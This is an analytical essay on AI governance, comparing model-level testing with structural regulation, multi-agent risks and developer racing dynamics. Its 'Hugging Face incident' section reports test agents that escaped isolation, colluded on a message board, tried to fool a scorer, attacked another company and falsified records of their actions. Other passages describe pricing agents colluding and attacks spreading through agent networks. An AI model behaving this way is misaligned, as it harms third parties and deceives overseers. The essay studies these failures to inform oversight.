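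Systems gain comes from adding tools, elaborate prompts or scaffolding. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw. Outside groups have since built systems for finding flaws automatically. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code for a cyber-espionage campaign. Scaffolds cost little compared with training a model, and once someone publishes a design, others can copy it freely.

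Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its testers don't have, such as classified data on pathogens or a government's list of undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance by the same amount as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. They say the gains from restricted assets are hard to estimate because outsiders can't test them. Only a few actors, most of them governments, hold such assets. This limits the danger from criminals but makes asset gain more relevant to power concentration.

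Further gains may come from robots and from models that keep learning after release. These models may come to differ from the versions that evaluators tested.

Not all of these gains support the structural argument. A better-funded evaluator could find much of the inference and systems gain, and a government could run tests with its own secret data. Suitable tests are possible in those cases, although nobody can anticipate every scaffold. Goemans and colleagues make a stronger claim about "diffusion effects", the combined effects of many AI systems in wide use. They argue that no one can predict these effects at the level of the model. Their examples are monoculture and cascading failures, such as a chain reaction among agents in a financial market.

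They first propose that evaluators test what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than the most the model could ever do. Developers would also watch for new techniques after release and re-test their models when one appears. Forecasting looks promising for inference gain, where researchers have found regular relationships between computing power and performance, but much less promising for restricted assets and diffusion, where even the present situation is hard to measure.

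Goemans and colleagues then add four layers of governance around the model, and are fairly frank about the difficulties:

| Layer | What it would govern | Limits the researchers concede |
|---|---|---|
| System | Products built on a model that add significantly to its abilities | Regulators would struggle to find the few important providers among many |
| Entity | A company's internal rules, structures and risk culture, possibly with a licence to operate | It does little about open-weight models or scattered responsibility, may favour established firms, and can turn into box-ticking |
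| Agent | What people delegate to agents and how agents identify themselves and interact | It needs better multi-agent evaluations, and technical infrastructure removes only some of the risk |
| Cloud | The rented computing power on which models run, through customer checks and monitoring for misuse | It may conflict with privacy rules, and misuse may not stand out from ordinary heavy use |

They want these layers to complement model-level rules and explicitly not to replace them. Societal resilience, meaning a community's ability to cope with and recover from harm, would have to deal with the remaining risk. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, goes further on one point, arguing that frontier AI changes too fast for the model to be a good basic unit of regulation and that rules should apply to companies.

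Goemans and colleagues respond to two objections. The first is that the base model still limits what tools and extra computing can achieve, since systems like Big Sleep relied on models at or near the frontier. They answer that as widely available models improve, more people can do dangerous things, even if the most dangerous abilities remain at the frontier. The second objection is that spreading effort across so many layers would produce an inefficient patchwork. They reply that waiting for model-level rules to fail would leave governments unprepared, but admit that some of their proposals can't be put into practice yet.

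Structural critics can best reply that most of these layers are still meant to catch dangerous abilities or misuse, only in more places. A company could have an excellent safety committee and still own most of the world's AI computing power. Entity governance also improves companies one at a time, and Dafoe argued in earlier work with Zwetsloot that changing one actor often barely changes a structural risk. A licensing requirement could even concentrate power further by keeping out new competitors. Agent governance comes closest to what structural critics want, because it regulates the interactions themselves.

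Goemans and colleagues expect the relative returns to model-level measures to fall as non-model gains grow, but they do not show how far regulators should move resources away from model tests. They also call for better ways to measure non-model gains. Until those exist, their argument is a stronger case for preparing the other layers than for any particular division of effort.

### Defences outside the model

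In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) use phishing to illustrate their argument. A phishing email may ask an employee to open an attachment before an urgent deadline, as many legitimate emails do. The harmful part is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. A developer would have to stop its model from writing any emails to prevent it from writing phishing emails, so email scanners and lists of malicious websites are better defences.

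The essay is mainly about misuse, as its authors state. They think the argument also applies, though less strongly, to many accidents and other failures, and they allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the context. The essay is not a general proof that model tests can't detect structural risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor still want adversarial testing, but as a source of early warning for people who build defences elsewhere. They also want outsiders to lead it. A developer that works hard to turn its own model into a hacking tool may succeed and then have no way to fix the problem, so it has an incentive not to try.

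They still do not favour restricting AI development. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a long essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its economic effects to take decades. They point out that companies in meatpacking, mining, steamboats and aviation once competed by neglecting safety, because other people bore the consequences. These races ended once regulation made the companies bear them, through inspections, liability or labelling.

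Narayanan and Kapoor's modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and now leads on safety, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax. They think Waymo's safety helped it succeed. A link between safety and success is plausible in Cruise's case, but four companies (the fourth is Tesla, whose case they leave open) are a small sample. Their counterexample is social media, where it is hard to trace a particular harm to a recommendation algorithm and regulators acted slowly. Several structural risks are more like social media in this respect, including the gradual loss of human influence, which nobody will investigate as they would a car crash.

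They see no straightforward reason for countries to race to adopt AI carelessly, because most accidents would happen at home. They note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but had no equivalent race over nuclear power. However, they exclude military AI from the analysis and worry more about how companies deploy AI than about how fast developers build it. Their optimism therefore does not apply to an arms race between states, and applies only partly to competition among developers to build the most capable model.

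They object most strongly to what they call nonproliferation, or policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build models or bans on open weights. The necessary knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. Restrictions would also leave the market to a few firms. If thousands of products then relied on one model, a single flaw would expose all of them, much as shared flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread between computers in the 2000s. Restrictions meant to slow a race could therefore increase both monoculture and power concentration. This may be the most serious difficulty for structural regulation, because structural critics are themselves concerned about both problems.

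In the 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with encryption software. The US government once imposed export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released some. It later gave up most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. For AI, Kapoor and Narayanan would prefer rewards for people who report software flaws, security testing for schools and hospitals, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They regard chip export controls as a modest measure, and think government evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare.

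*Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about biological weapons. If an attacker still needs synthetic DNA, specialised equipment and controlled materials, governments can restrict access to them, however capable the model becomes and whether or not it is open.

Resilience has its own weak points. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have underinvested in it. Resilience also needs legislatures, agencies and private firms to work together, and they do not think the US federal government is good at that. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry about weakened institutions, and that worry applies here too. DNA screening does not help if the danger is a government that has stopped depending on its citizens.

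How fast AI will spread is also in dispute. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but only for an estimated 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The survey is two years old and may be out of date, but their 2026 essay still finds unemployment below 5% and average economic growth. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claim that advanced AI, once it exists, will spread slowly. If it spreads quickly, societies will have much less time to adapt than they had with electricity.

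Another difficulty in the 2024 essay is who pays for defences outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor write that these defences impose large costs on the rest of society, and that no legal tool exists to make developers pay their share. They blame the same market failure for earlier safety races, which they say ended when regulation made companies bear the cost.

"AI as Normal Technology" criticises nonproliferation but supports some structural measures, such as protecting the free press, promoting competition and having several regulators rather than one. It treats power concentration as a serious risk, and as more important than the catastrophic scenarios if AI turns out to be a normal technology. It disagrees with other structural critiques mainly about which measures to use.

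### Where the views part

Some of these disagreements come from different values, such as how much liberty to give up for protection against an uncertain danger. Others depend on five questions that evidence could help to answer:

1. Can evaluators extend tests to groups of agents? If a simulation with many agents could predict how they would behave in a real market, testing could cover much of multi-agent risk. If the outcome depends on exactly which agents meet and in what numbers, regulators would need rules for the interactions themselves.

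2. Does competition undermine testing? Supporters of compulsory audits expect a shared test to relieve the pressure on developers. Their critics expect the same pressure to weaken the tests, for example by shortening them or lowering the standard. It would help to know what developers did to their own testing when a rival was close behind.

3. How much of power concentration can a test detect? A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would create a compulsory federal testing programme. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, its remit would include serious erosions of competition and civil liberties as well as weapons and loss of control. A test can show whether a model could do work that now gives many people a say in how power is used. Who would control that model is a separate matter.

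4. Can anyone measure a gradual loss of human influence in time to act? Early warning is only useful if a society can still reverse course when the warning comes. Supporters of resilience are counting on slow adoption to provide that time, so the speed of adoption in jobs and institutions that matter is important evidence.

5. Do structural levers do more good than harm? Licences might slow a race and entrench the largest firms. Releasing open models might spread power and also spread dangerous abilities. The answer may differ for each lever, so a regulator would have to compare its effects on all four risks, including the ones it was not designed to reduce.

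## Can tests be extended to many interacting agents?

A test of one agent leaves out its interactions with others, so evaluators can instead test agents in groups, such as two pricing agents in a simulated market or a thousand agents on one network. Researchers have done this often enough to show that groups fail in ways that their members do not. It is much less clear whether laboratory tests of groups can predict what will happen among deployed agents.

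### How groups fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes three kinds of failure by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal act in incompatible ways. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the US rule for making way for an emergency vehicle, which is to pull over to the right, and another on an Indian rule, which is to pull over to the left. Either rule works if everyone follows it, so each model would probably have passed a driving test in the country whose rule it had learned. When the two models shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

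Conflict occurs when agents have different goals and end up with an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. In the GovSim benchmark, 15 language models managed shared resources such as a fishing lake and a common pasture. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. When one agent took too much, others often responded by taking more.

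Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. In 2017, many German petrol stations began using algorithms that adjust prices to market conditions. A study found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in non-monopoly markets. Hammond and colleagues think these results strongly suggest that the algorithms adapted their strategies to collude. The evidence comes from prices rather than a record of an agreement, and agents that learn to avoid undercutting each other may not need an agreement to collude.

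Miscoordination should become rarer as models get better at communicating, but Hammond and colleagues warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents are also better at pursuing goals that harm others.

They also list seven risk factors that can lead to any of the three failures:

| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't, and may mislead them | A trading agent trained to make a profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark |
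| Network effects | Small errors or changes spread through connected agents | GPT-3.5 rewrote 100 news articles again and again, and its score on factual questions about them fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite |
| Selection pressures | Training and users' choices favour harmful traits | Over several generations of a cooperation game, groups of GPT-4 agents cooperated less and less |
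| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to each other in feedback loops | The Flash Crash of 2010 |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or they bind themselves to dangerous threats | Automated military deterrence |
| Emergent agency | Harmless parts combine into a system with new abilities or goals | An attacker gives each step of a cyberattack to a different model, each of which looks safe alone |
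| Multi-agent security | Connections between agents give attackers new ways in | One malicious image can spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents |

Many of these experiments used models that are now several years old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. The mechanisms are more likely to persist in newer models.

None of the three failures requires a misaligned agent, because a group of agents can do harm even when each one faithfully serves its principal, the person or organisation it works for. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. If a thousand people have such an assistant, every restaurant is fully booked by noon but half empty in the evening. A user who switches to a more considerate assistant will probably not get a table.

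The petrol algorithms also benefited their principals at the expense of drivers. In the emergency vehicle experiment, the two models even had the same goal. Making each agent more loyal to its principal would not have prevented any of these outcomes.

Interaction can also help. Hammond and colleagues note that AI systems could mediate disputes, monitor agreements or find compromises that people miss, and they acknowledge that their report leaves out almost all such benefits. A group of agents may therefore be safer or more dangerous than its members, which is another reason to test the group.

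### A thousand agents and one fault

Monoculture can cause harm even when the agents never communicate. Suppose a thousand hospitals each use an AI agent to schedule operations, and each agent fails on 1% of days.

If the failures are independent, agents fail at an average of 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 hospitals a day. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1, so on most days between 4 and 16 agents fail. The chance that a hundred fail on the same day is less than 1 in 10^60.

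Now suppose that all thousand agents run on the same model, and that a single trigger, such as an unusual date format in a national database, makes the model fail. The trigger appears on 1% of days and reaches every hospital, so all thousand lose their schedules on the same three or four days a year, and nothing goes wrong on the other days.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use an agent that fails on 1% of days. If the agents fail independently, about ten hospitals are affected on a typical day, and they can send urgent patients to their neighbours. If the agents all fail on the same days, no hospital has a working neighbour to send patients to. In both cases, a test of one agent would show a 1% failure rate, and the average number of failures would be ten a day.

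Most real cases would fall between these extremes. If the failures of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the variance in the number of failures is

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ],

where n is the number of agents and p is the chance that each one fails. With a correlation of only 0.05, the standard deviation rises from 3.1 to about 22. Days with fifty failures become plausible, although they would almost never happen if failures were independent. A weak link between pairs of agents, which would be easy to miss in a small trial, can matter a great deal in a large population.

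Evaluators can measure this correlation by testing many agents on the same inputs and counting how often they fail together. But they also need market data on how many hospitals use each model.

Testing the shared model is still worthwhile, because if an evaluator finds the date problem, one repair protects all thousand hospitals. This advantage of relying on one model applies only to faults that somebody finds in time.

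Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a few similar models, because the best models are expensive to train. Switching to another developer may not help as much as it seems, since developers train on overlapping data and their models may share weaknesses. Hammond and colleagues suggest using more varied models, introducing updates gradually, and keeping records of which products depend on which models.

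Variety among agents also carries risks. In the emergency vehicle experiment, the trouble came from mixing two models that tended to behave differently. A regulator therefore can't assume that a more varied population of agents is safer. That depends on whether the greater danger is agents failing together or misunderstanding each other.

### Two firms and two pricing agents

Several airlines have recently adopted pricing tools based on generative AI, so it matters whether such tools would collude. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested this in a simulated market where two firms sell competing products and each leaves its pricing to a separate agent. In every period, each agent sets a price, then sees both prices and the demand for its own product.

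The instructions tell each agent in everyday language to maximise long-term profit. They do not suggest colluding, punishing a rival or avoiding price wars, and they do not reveal that the rival is also a computer program. The agents can communicate only through the prices they set.

Economists' standard benchmark for competition in such a market is the Bertrand–Nash equilibrium, the prices at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. The agents quickly and consistently reached prices significantly above this level.

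Small changes in the instructions had a large effect. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but with the first version, the firms' profits came close to the most that a monopolist owning both could have earned.

Fish and colleagues then looked for the cause with a method that can't be used on human subjects. They returned a session to an earlier point, replaced the agent's written reasoning with text from another session about avoiding a price war, and let the simulation continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to answer a rival's low price with low prices of their own, a response that faded over several periods. In economic theory, this kind of punishment keeps cartel members from undercutting each other.

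The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the results also hold with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and when the two firms use different pricing agents or face unequal demand. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found related behaviour in a market where agents choose how much of several goods to sell. Those agents divided the market between them.

These experiments are good evidence that group tests can work. Two agents were enough to reveal a problem that depends on having a rival, and the researchers found part of the cause. A competition authority could run a similar test on any pricing agent before firms adopt it.

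The effect of the instructions is harder to test, because the firm that uses an agent writes them after the developer has finished testing. A few harmless-looking lines can bring profits close to the monopoly level, and no evaluator can try everything that firms might write. A laboratory market with two sellers also leaves out much of what happens in real markets, such as the arrival of new competitors. The German petrol data suggest that algorithmic collusion can survive outside the laboratory, but those algorithms were not language models.

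### What the benchmarks cover

Researchers have begun to turn such experiments into standard tests. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examines 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. Nine deal mainly with multi-agent risk, more than with any of the other nine risks in the survey, and Li and colleagues rate this coverage as high.

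Some of the nine show directly that a group can be less safe than a single agent. SafeAgents ran the same attacks on a single agent and on a team with a central coordinator. On one set of tasks, the attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against the single agent and 83.7% of the time against the team. In MultiAgentFraudBench, which simulates fraud on social platforms, collusion among agents roughly doubled the rate of fraud in the population, to 41%.

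ColludeBench measured the harm to buyers over 600 runs that included price-setting and auctions. When agents colluded, consumer surplus (the benefit buyers get beyond what they pay) fell from 79.3 to zero. A combined statistical test detected all the collusion with no false alarms, so hidden collusion can at least sometimes be detected in the laboratory.

Evaluators can still miss problems, however, if they check the wrong things. AgentLeak tested whether teams of agents leak private information. Many leaks occurred in messages between agents, and audits that checked only the final output missed 41.7% of the violations. Colosseum, another benchmark, found that evaluators could not reliably detect collusion just by asking a language model to judge the agents' behaviour. They also had to measure how far the group's result fell short of the best possible one.

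The high coverage rating reflects the number of benchmarks and their range of topics. All nine benchmarks run in sandboxes (closed test environments) and give the agents only a limited set of tools. None tests how failures spread between agents or how agents coordinate over long periods in real use. Six of the nine measure only safety, so a group of agents that refuses to do anything could score well. Only two had passed peer review by early 2026.

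The lack of realism is a serious weakness, because Li and colleagues find that unsafe behaviour is consistently more common in more realistic benchmarks than in less realistic ones that test similar risks. If the same is true of groups of agents, current multi-agent scores may understate how often they behave unsafely.

Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models in a similar order. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some disagreement is to be expected, because the four benchmarks test different kinds of behaviour and none deals mainly with multi-agent risk. Still, a regulator could reach quite different conclusions depending on which benchmark it relied on.

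### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to test separately found each other and began to work together. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigated at OpenAI's offices and described their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

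On 8 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent tries to break into a program through a specified flaw. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board. By 13 July they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

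The attack began with an attempt to cheat. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, though they did not intend this. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, and they had good reason to share what they learned. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents thought the scorer would check their records for cheating, but as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not built that check.

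The agents divided up the work to a surprising degree. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others ran experiments that would probably ruin their own results but give the group useful information. The investigators believe the group reached several milestones that even a single long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing joined in quickly. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but their reasoning showed that they were generally inclined to help their peers.

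OpenAI's oversight was weak in several places. The isolation failed, and OpenAI had deliberately turned off the classifiers that normally limit one model's cyber abilities. The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of the records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale. OpenAI reported that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

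The investigation had important limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site, and OpenAI set the dates they could examine. They could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, and they had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which they think cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The transcripts were so long that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although some of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. They found errors in its analysis and expect that others remain.

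OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account. The investigators say they have noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about the text, though they stand by their findings. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern, so they can't say how likely it is to happen again.

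The incident supports critics of isolated tests in one respect. ExploitGym scores each agent separately, and no such score could show that hundreds of agents would divide an attack among themselves. An evaluator who had successfully isolated the agents would not have seen this cooperation.

But the behaviour surfaced during testing, and the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. People who want regulation to keep relying mainly on tests can fairly say that a large evaluation revealed a group risk before the public had access to that model.

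This is a weaker defence of current testing than it sounds, because OpenAI did not design the evaluation to study groups. The discovery happened only because the isolation failed, which also led to a break-in at another company. A proper group test would let agents communicate inside a well-sealed environment while someone watched them.

A test of a single agent might also have given some warning. An evaluator could have shown one agent a fake message board with requests from invented peers, and the agent would probably have joined, since over 90% of the active agents did. That would have shown that the agent was willing to take part, but not what 700 agents could achieve together. The evaluator would also have had to think of the scenario beforehand.

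The incident was only partly structural. The danger grew with the number of agents, but one company ran them all and could have prevented the attack with better isolation. The incident is therefore a strong argument for testing agents in groups, but a much weaker one for new industry-wide rules. We can learn little from it about what happens when the agents belong to a thousand owners and no single company can stop them.

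### From a simulated market to a real one

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear in a network of specialised agents. In one of its examples, a group of agents produces a financial report. One agent finds the company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them and a coordinator writes the summary. Separate tests would show that none of the agents could do the whole job, even though the group can.

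Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the network itself. Signs of growing ability would include groups that regularly complete harder tasks than before, new combinations of agents that produce new skills, and stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. The network may become dangerous gradually, so they suggest tracking trends as well as setting thresholds.

They would also have agents trade in insulated markets, separated from the open internet and the real financial system, where people check what the agents produce before it affects anything outside. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that agents for high-risk sectors may first need testing in a completely closed market, while agents for low-risk sectors may not.

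An insulated market would be a much better test than a series of separate trials, and it might have contained something like the Hugging Face attack. But a market completely closed off from the world also differs from it in ways that may matter. If people have to approve every transaction, for example, the test will not show what happens when agents react to each other within milliseconds.

Group tests of any kind are best at showing that a failure is possible. They can also show what makes a failure more likely, because evaluators can change one feature at a time, as Fish and colleagues did with the instructions. They are much worse at showing that a failure will not happen, since a different group might behave differently.

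One obstacle is the number of agents. Hammond and colleagues think simulating a large population of the most advanced agents would cost too much, and suggest using smaller models that imitate them in a narrow field. OpenAI's tens of thousands of agents show that a large developer can afford big experiments, at least with its own models.

The mix of agents is harder to reproduce. With 20 kinds of agent, there are 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 184,756 groups of ten, even if each kind appears only once and always has the same instructions. Many of the agents that a new model will interact with belong to other developers, who may not want to share them with a competitor. Others don't exist yet. Releasing the model also changes the mix that evaluators were trying to copy, because users write their own instructions for it and other firms adapt their agents to it.

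Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could help developers test their agents together, for example through AI safety institutes. This would make the mix of agents more realistic on the day of the test, but it would not show what the mix will be six months later.

An approximate mix may be good enough for some tests. A test for shared failures, for example, needs common inputs and reasonable market-share figures, but it doesn't matter much whether a model has 40% or 42% of the market. Approximation is more dangerous where a gradual change can cause a sudden shift. Hammond and colleagues warn that this can happen in networks, where a few more connections may change how the whole system behaves. A simulation with slightly too few connections to trigger that change would look reassuring.

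The best way to settle the question would be to check whether group tests predict accurately. Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well tests and simulations match real deployments. Before agents enter a market, evaluators could publish forecasts of outcomes such as the size of price rises or the number of agents that fail on the same day, then compare them with what happens. The German petrol market would have been a good test case. A simulation run in 2016 would have passed if it had predicted that margins would rise by about 28% where there were two competitors.

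Relying on group tests would be justified if their forecasts stayed accurate in several markets as new models arrived. Repeated errors after small changes in the number or mix of agents would be evidence against relying on them.

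## Does competition between developers undermine testing?

Testing takes time, and a bad result can delay a release, so a developer with a rival close behind has a reason to test less. If developers do so, testing will be weakest when competition is most intense, even for dangers that evaluators can measure well. Researchers have modeled this competition mathematically, and in 2026 the leading developers supplied evidence both for and against the claim that it undermines testing.

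### Skimping on safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an early formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

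A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, but considers losing to a safe rival as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team could do better by changing only its own. Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. It also makes its own AI more dangerous by ε, which matters only if it wins, and it wins one time in n, so it loses ε/n. Gain and loss balance at

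s = μ / (e × n),

or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity both push safety down. A larger μ pushes it up, because when teams differ widely in capability, skimping on precautions is less likely to change who wins.

They also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

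| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually add danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ = 4 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

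When every team knows the others' capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and it takes precautions in proportion to its lead. If the lead is Δ, its safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a rival right behind it takes almost no precautions. This is awkward for a regime centred on evaluations, because published capability scores help developers work out how close their rivals are.

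The model assumes that there is one race with one winner, each team chooses its safety level once, total safety is possible, and all teams suffer equally from a disaster. Real developers release many AI models and respond to what their rivals do, and a company that ships two weeks late rarely loses everything. The model is therefore useful mainly for showing which changes in a race make skimping on safety more tempting, and its percentages are not forecasts.

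### Two firms and one prize

An invented example with only two firms makes the temptation easier to see. The prize is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. If both firms test fully, each wins half the time, and the winner causes a catastrophe 2% of the time. A firm that cuts its testing wins 80% of the time against a careful rival, but if it wins, its risk of catastrophe is 10%. If both cut, each again wins half the time. A firm can then expect:

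| | Rival tests fully | Rival cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests fully | 49 | 19.6 |
| Firm cuts testing | 72 | 45 |

The 72, for example, is 0.8 × 0.9 × 100. Each firm expects more if it cuts testing, whatever its rival does, so both cut and expect 45 each. If both had tested, they would have expected 49 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

When both firms cut testing, the chance of a catastrophe is 10%. If a regulator forces only one firm to test fully, the other still cuts testing and wins 80% of the time, so the total risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2%, or 8.4%. If the regulator requires both firms to test fully, the risk falls to 2%.

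A perfect test of either model might reveal the 2% or 10% risk, but not the payoff of 72 that tempts a firm to cut testing, because that payoff depends on the rival. Critics of evaluation-centred regimes are right about this. But the remedy in the example is itself a testing rule. Once it binds both firms, neither can gain by hurrying, and both end up better off. A test that every competitor must pass is therefore a structural measure, as supporters of compulsory audits have argued.

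The rule binds only firms in the regulator's jurisdiction. If one of the two firms is abroad, the risk stays at 8.4%. The domestic firm's expected payoff also drops from 45 to 19.6, which explains why governments hesitate to slow their own companies.

The rule also needs enforcement. A firm would test fully, whatever its rival did, if it expected to lose more than 25.4 by cutting its testing. If inspectors catch only one violation in four, the fine has to exceed 101.6, which is more than the prize. Giving inspectors better access to what happens inside companies may therefore do more good than raising fines.

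Much depends on the 80%, an assumption about how much speed a firm gains by cutting its tests. If a firm that cut its tests beat a careful rival less than about 54% of the time, both firms would test without regulation. Testing might slow a firm only a little if evaluators work while engineers prepare the release. Customers or recruits might also prefer the careful firm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic, which he runs, set out to create a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. In a later essay, he says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies often become more interested in the practice.

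Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which encourages others to race too. A company can improve its rivals' safety practices while also pushing them to develop AI faster.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether the prisoner's dilemma describes the real situation. It argues that people overestimate the benefits of racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The two-firm table treats the rival's choice as fixed when the firm makes its own. If cutting causes a careful rival to cut as well, the firm should compare 49 with 45 instead of 72, and testing is the better choice.

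### Laggards and safer technology

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they know how to make it safer. It finds that a close race is not always the most dangerous kind. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. If they are highly hostile and the laggard is fairly near the leader, the laggard cuts corners because that is its best chance of winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A regulator who wants to know whether competition is weakening testing should therefore look at the developers in second and third place as well as the leader.

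Safety research can also partly offset its own benefits. Stafford and colleagues find that when competitors are avoiding the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer may tempt someone to use them. Suppose, in the two-firm example, that cutting tests carried a 70% risk of catastrophe. A firm that cut tests would then expect a payoff of 24 if its rival tested and 15 if its rival also cut them, both less than it would get by testing. Both firms would therefore test, and the total risk would be 2%. If researchers then reduced the risk from cutting tests to 10%, both firms would cut them, and the total risk would rise to 10%.

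Safety research is still worthwhile. If researchers reduced the risk of cutting to 1%, everyone would be safer. But a technical advance may lead developers to test less, and a binding rule on testing becomes more valuable when that happens.

### Whether firms can restrain each other

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) whether firms might slow down without a regulator. They start from an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked if he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

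In one model of competition between AI firms, each firm advances until it stops for good. If firms can immediately see a rival stop and trust each other to be rational, the race ends at a definite point. If news of a stop arrives too slowly, or each firm has too little trust that its rival would ever stop, both may keep going until a disaster occurs. But better information doesn't always help. A firm that can quickly see its rival stop may prefer to stop second, and with a middling level of trust, this temptation can destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped early.

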